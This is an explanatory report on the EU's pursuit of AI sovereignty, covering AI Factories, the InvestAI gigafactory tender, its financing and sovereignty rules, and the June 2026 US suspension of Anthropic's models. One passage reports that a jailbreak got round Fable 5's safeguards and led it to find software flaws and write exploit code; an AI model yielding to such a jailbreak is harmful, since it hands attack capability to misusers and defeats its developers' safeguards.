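# European digital sovereignty, AI Factories and the InvestAI gigafactory plan

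## Why the EU wants its own AI capacity

The European Union relies mainly on American companies for its most advanced artificial intelligence, and on American-designed chips to run it. Since early 2025 it has been trying to build its own capacity. It is opening public supercomputers, called AI Factories, to companies and inviting bids for much larger industrial sites called AI gigafactories. France, more than any other member state, also promotes Mistral, a Paris company that develops AI models. The stated goal is digital sovereignty, which means that a state, or the EU as a whole, can decide how its digital technology works and who governs it, and that no other power can cut it off.

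Strategic autonomy, the ability to act alone where necessary, is an older and wider EU aim than digital sovereignty. Officials first applied the phrase to defence, and later to trade and technology. The term "digital sovereignty" entered academic and political debate in the early 2000s, according to the market research firm IDC (2025), and still has no settled meaning. Some people use it to mean keeping research skills in Europe, others to mean leading the markets that such research opens up. The European Parliament's *Report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2025), which its industry committee drew up, defines technological sovereignty as the capacity to design, develop and scale up the digital technologies that Europe's economy, its citizens and its "open strategic autonomy" need. The autonomy is "open" in that the definition includes working with trusted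 countries outside the EU, so the official goal is not self-sufficiency, although politicians often talk as if it were.

AI came into this debate largely through worry about economic growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness. According to a Council of the EU summary, he called for urgent action to close the innovation gap, listed secure and sovereign cloud infrastructure among the things Europe lacks, and raised concerns about reliance on non-EU providers. Five months later the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, told governments in Paris that three new generations of models had appeared in little more than a year. She said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and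 that this one was about action. She also announced InvestAI, the investment initiative behind the gigafactories.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Training the strongest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of AI processors, chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Running the finished model also takes a little processor time for every question a user asks. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which they can end at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Companies without enough processors usually rent them from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The nearest public counterpart is EuroHPC, the joint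 body through which the EU and participating states buy and run shared supercomputers. The EU's share of the money comes from its seven-year budget, and the current one ends in 2027.

The Commission brought its plans together in the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, the use of AI in industry and the public sector, and simpler rules. A year later, The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* (2026) reported that there were 19 AI Factories, with 13 "antennas" to give more regions access to them. The Commission had launched a strategy to make more data available for AI development, opened an office to help technology workers move between India and the EU, and begun funding calls worth up to €1 billion for AI in strategic sectors. It had also set up a help desk for the AI Act, the EU's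 law on AI systems, and proposed amendments to cut the cost of complying with EU rules.

### The arguments for European capacity

Much of the European debate concerns the fear, described by Reiners (2026) in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, that Washington could cut off Europe's access to American AI services. The fear rests on three premises: that hospitals, ministries and companies are coming to depend on AI services, that an American provider has to obey an American order, and that nobody could put a replacement in place fast enough. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential contender, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology can be unplugged overnight. Donald Trump had already given the fear some substance in August 2025, when he threatened countries that enforce digital regulation with tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American technology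 and chips. Fermigier (2025), in *Fact from Fiction*, an essay for the EuroStack campaign for European-made technology, called this economic coercion and blamed Europe for preferring rules to industrial strategy.

The Commission has since responded to the same fear by proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act is part of the Tech Sovereignty package of 3 June 2026, which the Commission's page *Strengthening Europe's Tech Sovereignty* outlines. The draft would in effect exclude non-European companies from the most sensitive public contracts in sectors such as defence and healthcare. According to Euronews (2026), this is because a foreign government might otherwise cut off access to hospitals or fighter jets.

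Foreign law can also matter when no service is cut off. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. The European Parliament briefing *European Software and Cyber Dependencies* (2025) concludes that keeping data in Europe does not solve this problem, and that the "sovereign cloud" services sold by hyperscalers solve only part of it, because ownership and legal control remain outside the EU. The reasoning is sound, but it concerns who owns and operates the machines. It gives little reason to train European models, because a European operator could address the problem while running a foreign open-weight model.

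Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, makes the economic case for European AI, which his company sells. The Parliament Magazine's *How the EU became a digital colony* reported his warning at Davos that Europe risked becoming "a colony in AI", importing 95% of its digital services and AI from the United States. He assumes that AI will account for a growing share of economic output, and that the profits and skilled jobs will go where the companies that own the technology are based. The Parliament briefing estimates that about €264 billion a year, around 1.5% of the EU's GDP, already goes to foreign cloud and software providers, though that sum covers far more than AI and European firms get useful tools for it.

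In Paris, von der Leyen's case rested on a shortage of computing power. The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen launches EU's AI plan with €200 billion in investment* reported that her model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many states share. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) likewise presents large infrastructure as a condition for developing the most complex models openly and collaboratively. In her September 2025 address to Parliament, quoted at length in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), von der Leyen said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and that gigafactories would help start-ups train and deploy their next models.

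This part of the case does not depend on Washington being reliable, but it does assume that European start-ups cannot rent the computing capacity they need. Scarcity lends that assumption some support. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that even the American developer Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity belonging to its competitor xAI.

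### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Nine days after the Commission presented its package, Europeans lost access to two leading American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both had the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order was based on export control law, which governs what technology may go to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched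 both models off for everybody but kept its other models running.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The jailbreak's seriousness is still disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It adds that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites press reports that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

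The US controls applied to allies too. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The same report lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access without notice, but it also describes ENISA as still negotiating for access days before, so it is unclear what the agency lost. The Commission negotiated with the White House. On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic announced the restoration of Mythos 5 the same day, although on 30 June it was still working with the government to widen access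 to international partners.

Most European officials took the order as confirmation of what they already thought. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and the Commission saw another reason to strengthen technological sovereignty (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). Austria instead urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*).

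Executives were more cautious about what to do. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty and chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously before. He advised companies to reduce their critical dependencies while alternatives mature, since no ready substitute existed. Arno Schäfer of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud provider that stands to gain from such worries, called sovereignty a question of business continuity. Yet in a survey Birchall cites, 43% of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when deciding where to run AI.

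The French MP Philippe Latombe said that Washington had used a kill switch against Europe. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, thinks he was wrong. The administration reportedly first asked for a voluntary withdrawal that would have applied to Americans as well. US law offered no obvious, immediate way to order a domestic shutdown, and the strongest tool available, export control, distinguishes people by nationality. Americans then lost the models along with everyone else. This explanation fits the known facts better than Latombe's. The episode still shows Europe's dependence, because one government removed a product from the whole world, with a reported ninety minutes' warning and on evidence that it did not publish. Trump's threat of August 2025 is better evidence that the US is willing to use technology exports to pressure Europe.

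The damage was probably small, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers rates as comparable to Fable 5, stayed available, and few European public services had yet built leading American models into their work. The case also supports gigafactories less strongly than the reaction to it suggested. No European data centre could have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic held the weights and had to obey the order. Europeans would have needed another model of similar quality and machines to run it on.

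### The 80% figure

Officials often say that the EU relies on non-EU countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The claim dates back at least to September 2023, when it appeared without a source in the European Commission's *Report on the state of the Digital Decade 2023* (2023). The nearest footnote, which cites CERRE's *Digital Industrial Policy for Europe* (2022), belongs to the next sentence, about semiconductors. Read literally, the report also applies the percentage only to "digital products", since it adds the other three categories after the words "as well as for".

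Later sources changed what the 80% referred to. By June 2025 the Parliament's committee report had applied it to all four categories, again without a source. In June 2026 the Commission's page on tech sovereignty limited it to "key" digital products. The Center for the Governance of Change's *Securing Europe’s Digital Future* presents it as a share of the digital infrastructure and services that Europeans import. Digital Watch's *Europe rethinks dependence on US Big Tech* credits it to "European Parliament data", though the committee report gives no data for it.

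One possible source of the Commission's figure is Maximilian Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu's Digital Dependence Index, which the Bonn research centre CASSIS (2022) presented. It scores 23 countries on trade in digital goods and services, communication infrastructure and intellectual property, nearly the same categories as in the Commission's sentence. This resemblance does not prove a link, and the Commission did not cite the index for its claim. If the figure did come from the index, it would be a score on a composite scale, not a share of purchases. High scores are also common. *Digital Autonomy*, a paper on the index's results, classed 87% of the countries as highly vulnerable in 2019.

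The Commission's 2023 report contains firmer numbers. The EU's share of world revenue from information and communication technology fell from 21.8% in 2013 to 11.3% in 2022, while the American share rose from 26.8% to 36%. The EU and the United States both depend on Asia for up to 75–90% of semiconductor production. None of these figures measures dependence on AI. The Polish Economic Institute (2025) argues that the EU's official digital indicators did not properly capture sovereignty, which may help to explain why such a loose number is still used. That number is best read as a rough sign that the dependence is large.

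### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and AI Frontiers notes that Meta's models still did not match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe's record with sovereignty projects is also discouraging. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025) criticises GAIA-X, a European cloud federation, for focusing on reducing foreign dependence instead of building lasting businesses. Foreign suppliers object too. The trade group CCIA, quoted in ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence*, called the June package a "dangerous recipe for progressive market shutdown".

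Defenders answer that hardly anyone proposes full independence. Warner, who considers it prohibitively expensive, describes sovereignty as a matter of degree and would concentrate on a few points of control. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants to cut dependence on American technology services from 80% to 40% by 2030, an ambitious target that would still leave much American technology in place. How much Europe has to spend depends on which argument for sovereignty it accepts. Insurance against a cut-off requires a model good enough to keep a hospital or a ministry working, even if it is some way behind the best. Keeping the profits of AI in Europe is far harder, because customers would have to choose European companies while American products are still on sale.

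Mutual dependence might protect Europe more cheaply. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI needs. ECIPE's *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy* argues more generally that Europe exports technology others cannot easily replace, and that such ties work as a hedge. On this view, the EU should make other countries depend on it more, for instance by hosting more of the computing that American developers need.

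Europe's leverage has had mixed results so far. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) treats the Dutch ban on exporting ASML's most advanced machines to China as a sign of how little control Europe has over its strongest bargaining asset. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, it had informal assurances that it would not have to copy US chip export controls, for example on ASML's equipment. Its senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he got no such guarantee. ASML's position also did not prevent the June order, though it may still deter a deliberate and lasting cut-off, which would give Europe a reason to retaliate.

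Open-weight models give another reason to doubt that Europe should pay to train its own. Nobody can withdraw a model that a European company has already downloaded. Reiners considers the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American models and much cheaper to run, and according to AI Frontiers, open alternatives are only months behind. However, the EU now treats China as a "systemic rival" and has grown warier of Chinese technology, so relying on these models would replace one awkward supplier with another. The developers could also stop publishing new versions, leaving downloaded models further behind each month. Open-weight models are a weaker argument against building European computing than against training European models, since anyone who downloads Kimi or Qwen still needs processors to run it.

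## AI Factories and gigafactories: how the computing is bought and paid for

The EU's public AI computing grew out of its supercomputers for science. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) dates from 2018. In 2024 the EU amended the regulation behind it to add AI Factories to its tasks, EUbusiness reports. These centres offer support staff and services as well as computing time.

EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a slide deck shown to prospective bidders that June, puts the investment in AI Factories at €2.6 billion. That is an average of less than €140 million for each of the 19 factories in 16 countries, not counting the 13 antennas. The participating states match the EU's contribution.

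Researchers, public bodies and companies across Europe can apply for time on the machines through EuroHPC's access calls. Start-ups and small and medium-sized companies also get free, tailored support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Since January 2026, member states have been able to give EuroHPC some of their time on the machines, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies to use for research and innovation.

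The largest machine is JUPITER, in Germany, which EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places among the ten most powerful in the world. EuroHPC estimates its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. This unit compares the performance of AI processors with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip, so one newer chip counts as more than one. A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. These capacity and spending figures do not measure how heavily companies use the AI Factories, which would be better evidence of whether Europe needs much larger sites.

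### From InvestAI to the tender

The official case for gigafactories is that AI Factories are too small. According to the preamble to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, even the most advanced AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and the next generation of leading models will need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors.

When von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025, the target was €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The EU planned to pay only part of each sum. The European Commission describes the €20 billion as a mixture of private investment and financing from the EU, the European Investment Bank and member states. An informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states by June 2025. This showed wide interest, but replying to an informal call requires much less commitment than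 submitting a bid backed by investors.

EuroHPC did not have the legal power to support AI gigafactories, so the EU amended the EuroHPC regulation again in January 2026. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said in a Q&A that it planned to open bidding in "February 2026 or later". By June the target was early July, and the call opened on 30 July. It covers up to seven sites, more than the EU first intended. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong early interest.

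The delay made the money harder to arrange. Member states could pay their share with unspent grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. A call in February would have given them about six months, instead of one, to do this after seeing the tender terms.

### How the purchase works

The January regulation allows two kinds of EU support. EuroHPC can pay for part of the computing equipment and own the corresponding share of the machine, or it can promise to buy computing time. Before the tender, EuroHPC expected to let bidders choose between them, but the final text, EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), includes only the second, which it calls the "off-take model". Open Future describes this approach as "public money as guaranteed demand".

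Member states that want to take part first sign a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC and commit money for a site on their territory. A state owes nothing if EuroHPC selects no site there. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies then bid, each under a coordinator that EU owners control. EuroHPC ranks the bids and offers contracts from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

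A winning consortium has to raise the money, buy the processors, build the site and pay its running costs. Under the terms in the June slides, it has up to 18 months to get the first stage working, and it receives public money only after EuroHPC has accepted the site as ready. It can then claim payment each quarter for the services it delivered in that quarter. In principle, each purchase contract lasts at most five years.

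The consortium therefore carries the risk of building late or over budget. In return, it gets an anchor customer, a large buyer whose advance commitment it can show to banks and investors before construction starts. EuroHPC expects this to help attract more than €20 billion of private investment across the seven sites.

The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must pay at least as much as the EU. Under EuroHPC's earlier guidance, computing equipment includes processors, memory, storage, networking, racks, their dedicated cooling and power systems, and software, but not the building or general site utilities. The EU's share of the whole project's cost is therefore below 17%. If the states pay exactly as much as the EU, public purchases can reach about a third of the equipment cost, and the consortium has to find other customers for the remaining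 capacity.

The public buyers want more than processor time. The tender divides services into three layers. The first covers access to the machines and the software that schedules work on them. The second adds ready-made tools for developing, testing and running models. The third provides access to finished models and other specialised services. EuroHPC plans to split its initial purchases equally between the second and third layers at the medium-sized sites, and 60–40 in favour of the second layer at the large ones.

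EuroHPC can then pass its computing time on to users. Under the regulation, public bodies get it free. Small and fast-growing companies also get it free for their own innovation work. Larger companies get free time only for research and innovation that the EU has funded or formally endorsed. EuroHPC may also give free time, through an EU-wide competition, to European projects that develop advanced open models.

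Projects hoping to train a leading European model on public computing time may struggle to get enough processors at once. A large training run needs thousands of them simultaneously, and the public share of a site has to fit around the work of commercial customers. For exceptionally heavy jobs, the tender requires a consortium to provide one undivided block of computing only "on a best-efforts basis". A contract that guarantees a certain number of hours therefore does not guarantee that enough processors will be available together.

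### The two lots and their cost

The tender has two parts, called lots. Lot 1 is for medium-sized gigafactories and Lot 2 for large ones. In each lot, a site opens at a smaller size and expands later.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) | Both lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents after expansion | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
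| EU money for the first stage | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for expansion, at most | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |
| EU money plus equal state funding, at most | €4 billion | €6 billion | €10 billion |

The chip minimums and the sums of money are the same as in the June slides, which EuroHPC had labelled preliminary and non-binding.

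Only the first €1 billion of EU money comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, wrote that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion in the headlines was committed. Equal state funding brings the firm public commitment to €2 billion, or roughly 7% of the headline sum.

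The guaranteed public purchases are modest for a single site. A medium-sized gigafactory can count on €200 million from the EU and the states together, or €40 million a year if they spread it over five years, and a large one can count on twice as much. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion in investment. The first stage will cost less, but lenders will still have to judge a consortium mainly by its commercial customers. For comparison, the €1 billion that the EU has set aside for all seven sites is roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for one month of computing.

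The 17% cap could also keep a large site from receiving its full allowance. A consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone to qualify for €1 billion from the EU. A site costing €5 billion in total could receive less than €850 million, because some of that total would have to go on things other than equipment. The €10 billion is therefore best read as an upper limit on EU money plus the equal match from states, although states may choose to add more than their minimum.

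Four of the seven gigafactories need only 75,000 H100-equivalents even after they expand, so the figure of 100,000 chips each that press reports often give is misleading. The smallest permitted first stage is barely larger than JUPITER. H100-equivalents also measure performance rather than the number of chips. EuroHPC expects bidders to install the newest processors, and if each did the work of four H100s, a consortium could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents with 25,000 chips. A consortium can also split a large gigafactory between locations, with 75,000 H100-equivalents at its main site and the rest elsewhere, including in another member state.

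These numbers are minimums, though, and consortia may build as much as they like without extra public money. If all seven sites reached only their final minimums, Europe would gain 25 times JUPITER's capacity, a very large increase for European public computing even if each site is smaller than the headlines suggest.

### How EuroHPC scores the bids

EuroHPC first rules out consortia that lack the necessary finances or experience. According to the June slides, a consortium needed an average annual turnover of more than €200 million over the last three financial years. It also needed recent experience of building and running an AI data centre with at least 5 megawatts of computing load, and at least €5 million in revenue from selling such a centre's services to a varied group of customers.

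Independent experts then assess each remaining bid on its technical quality, its likely effect on European AI and its finances. The technical score includes energy efficiency and security of supply, and the assessment of impact includes the bid's contribution to European sovereignty. A financial institution appointed by EuroHPC's governing board examines whether the business plan is viable.

This assessment is one of three components in the final ranking. The second rewards the number of AI processors, adjusted for performance, and the range of services. The third is the price per processor-hour for public users, also adjusted for performance, with full marks for the cheapest bid. The adjustment matters because an hour on a fast new chip can cost more than an hour on an H100 and still be better value. The final tender keeps this structure, but EuroHPC had not yet decided how much weight each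 component would carry when it presented the tender in June.

The method encourages consortia to promise large sites and low prices, and some of those promises will be hard to judge. Bidders have to quote prices for the expansion as well as the first stage, without knowing whether the EU will have the money to buy the extra computing time or which chips will be on sale by then. The June slides allow the price and technology to be updated before the expansion. Few companies could offer a fixed price so far ahead without such updates, but the updates also mean that the cheapest bid may not stay the cheapest.

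### Bidders and timetable

Eighteen member states had signed the joint procurement agreement when the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform published *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. They were the EU's five most populous countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), its three Nordic members, the three Baltic states, and Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Portugal and Slovakia. Fewer than half of them will host a full-sized gigafactory, but cross-border projects can place smaller sites in other countries. Agence Europe lists Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland among the countries taking part in Lot 1.

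EuroHPC has moved the deadline for bids twice. In October it extended the original deadline of 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was probably less serious than it sounds, because three weeks of the original period remained and consortia have little reason to submit such complicated bids early.

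The second extension, on 5 November, points to a more serious difficulty. EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 and left Lot 2 at 3 December. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the change was meant to give all member states time to complete their national budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. Under the June terms, states must make those commitments binding six weeks before bids close. If that rule still applies, Lot 1 governments have until 24 December. A site cannot receive EU money without matching funds, so a slow national budget can delay a project even when its investors are ready.

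No public list of Lot 2 bidders had appeared by 5 December, two days after the deadline, but several groups had announced their plans. One of the most detailed plans comes from AI Gigafactory Northern. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists its members as the telecoms companies Nokia and Telia, the computing providers Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage. They would spread the processors over sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

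The French group AION announced a $10 billion project before the tender opened, when the EU still planned five sites. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* lists the chip designers VSORA and SiPearl, the AI developers Kyutai and H Company, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face among the project's backers. In the June slides, states were asked to support only one lot each. On that basis, a French bid would belong to Lot 1, and AION would have until February to submit it.

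Spain's candidate is a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. Its backers include the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction group ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, a state technology agency and the Catalan government. In September Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported that the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for the gigafactory only about two weeks before bids were due.

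Portugal proposes the port of Sines and has offered up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The €200 million equals the state contribution for the first stage of a large site. In Germany, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) names Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, among the contenders.

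According to notes by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, neither Blue Swan, a project near Schweinfurt led by the Bavarian state, nor Romania's Black Sea AI Gigafactory has a clear industrial leader. This could count against both in a tender meant for industry-led sites. Romania was also not among the eighteen states that had signed the procurement agreement.

EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months. In the June slides, the first contracts come roughly six to ten weeks after bidding closes. On that schedule, the large sites would have to open by about July or August 2028, and the medium-sized ones that autumn. Once the EU has the money for its share, expansion could take up to another year.

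## How independent the gigafactories would be

In the tender, EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep "autonomous control and oversight" over each gigafactory. Most of the detailed conditions concern control of the site. The requirements for the technology inside, which will be largely American at first, are much less demanding.

### The sovereignty conditions

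Each consortium needs a coordinator that has its legal seat in a member state and is controlled by EU companies or citizens. Without this rule, a foreign company could win the contract through a European subsidiary that it still controlled. EuroHPC's test of control covers majority ownership, veto rights, the make-up of the board, and commercial or financial ties that give an outsider decisive influence. The coordinator must also lead the project and cannot serve as an administrative front.

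The other members of a consortium can come from outside Europe. During negotiations on the January regulation, the Council of the European Union (2025) reported that it had strengthened the safeguards on outside participants to protect the EU's strategic interests. The tender still admits companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the United States. EuroHPC's reason is that the EU market may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs.

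Operational data, including logs and metadata, must stay on EU territory and under the law of a member state. Staff of the coordinator or the host organisation must run the critical systems from inside the EU. These rules make it harder for a foreign administrator to copy users' work or lock them out. The US CLOUD Act can apply even to data stored in the EU, so EuroHPC also requires protection from foreign law.

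The tender's strictest protection against foreign law does not cover the United States, the country whose laws worry Europeans most. The general clauses require a site to be immune from interference and unauthorised access that stem from non-EU laws. The most detailed clause requires data to be free, in law and in practice, from foreign court orders, security demands and export restrictions, but it refers only to "ineligible third countries". The United States is eligible as an OECD member. A bidder still could not safely ignore the US CLOUD Act, because the general clauses apply.

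The operator also has to screen everyone who asks for access. The screening is meant to stop, for example, a company with ties to a hostile government from training models on machines that European taxpayers help pay for. It covers the whole site, including any capacity a large customer rents and resells.

Each gigafactory will have a public governance body of representatives from the Commission and the states that fund the site. It must approve in advance any sensitive access agreement with users from outside the EU, any major change in ownership or finances, and any significant change in the site's purpose. The Council of the European Union includes moving critical assets out of the EU among the changes that need approval. The body can therefore block a European consortium from selling to a foreign buyer after it wins. The consortium remains free to manage day-to-day operations.

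All these conditions are mandatory, but EuroHPC treats only some, such as control of the coordinator and the location of the site, as pass-or-fail eligibility tests. Experts grade how well each bid meets the others. The criterion most directly about sovereignty, "EU added value", carries 60 of the 100 points for impact, and EuroHPC rejects any bid that scores below 35 on it. Impact makes up a fifth of the quality score, and quality makes up half of the final ranking, so this criterion accounts for 6% of the result, compared with 25% for price. Sovereignty also affects parts of the technical score, but a consortium that clears the minimum still has little to gain from doing much better.

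### American chips

EuroHPC's table of performance scores lists eleven processors, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Bidders can propose others if they calculate the scores themselves, but the EU accepted early on that most of the chips will be foreign. In December 2025 the Commission, the European Investment Bank and the European Investment Fund agreed on how to finance the sites. According to Open Future's *Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) on AI Gigafactories* (2025), the three institutions required consortia to be European-led so that the infrastructure would remain a sovereign asset even with imported processors.

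The EU has tried to secure its chip supply through diplomacy. In an August 2025 joint statement on trade with the United States, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* notes that the deal has no binding way to fund or allocate the purchases and does not guarantee supply. The Commission followed the deal with letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which are supposed to give consortia "seamless access" to hardware, according to an announcement republished by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Such letters are not normally enforceable, and the companies could not guarantee delivery because the US government could block the exports.

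EuroHPC can also negotiate framework contracts for processors, which every consortium could then use. Buying together might get them better prices and earlier deliveries, but it would not protect them from a change in US export rules.

The chips would also come with American conditions. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) describes a planned contract clause that would require consortia buying US processors to guarantee compliance with "any restrictions imposed by the USA" on how the site uses them. The clause refers to the August 2025 joint statement, in which the EU also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep advanced technology from leaking to countries of concern. Under the final tender, experts consider export control compliance when they score a bid's supply chain.

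A site can obey these restrictions and still formally meet the condition of immunity from foreign interference. The tender mostly rules out interference that is "undue" or "unauthorised", and a restriction that the contract requires the operator to follow is arguably neither. But the clause would give the US government a say in who may use the machines and for what. If the US barred people of a certain nationality from its newest chips, much as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, a European operator would have to enforce the ban under its contract with an EU body. The conditions therefore protect users' data better than their access to the processors. Despite the informal assurances the EU received when it joined Pax Silica, the gigafactories could end up applying some US chip export controls by contract.

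A US export ban would still do less immediate damage than the withdrawal of a model that runs on American servers. Processors already installed in Europe normally run without further permission from the manufacturer, so users could keep running open-weight models on them. But the operator would lose new deliveries and probably spare parts, repairs and software updates. Its capacity would shrink as chips failed, while competitors elsewhere moved to better ones. If the US restricted the use of the chips as well as their sale, the compliance clause would also apply to the installed machines.

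A ban would hurt most if it came between the two stages of construction. The seven sites must eventually reach at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, and 380,000 of these come with the expansion, so almost two-thirds of the minimum capacity depends on chips that will not arrive until 2028 or later.

European alternatives are scarce. Of the two chip designers behind the French AION project, SiPearl designs general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips, and VSORA focuses on chips for running models rather than training them. Both depend on factories in Asia, so using a European design would only partly reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* mentions the hope that the sites will stimulate European chip design, but the tender does little to bring this about. It encourages bidders to consider European hardware by the second stage, but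 lets them judge whether the chips are mature and competitive enough. A consortium that has to compete on price and performance will probably choose Nvidia or AMD.

EuroHPC asks for more independence in software. It expects each site to run a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software, as much of it open source as possible, by the fourth year after opening. Until then, hyperscalers and other specialised cloud companies can help run the services. Public payments last for five years from the opening, so a consortium could switch with only about a year of its first contract left. The chipmaker would probably still supply the basic software that makes its processors work.

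### Hyperscalers as customers

A consortium has to sell most of its capacity to commercial customers, and EuroHPC bases 40% of the quality score on whether the finances look sound. Bidders can strengthen their case with letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers, and hyperscalers are obvious companies to approach. Open Future, a group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, cites the Commission's finding that data centre operators often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

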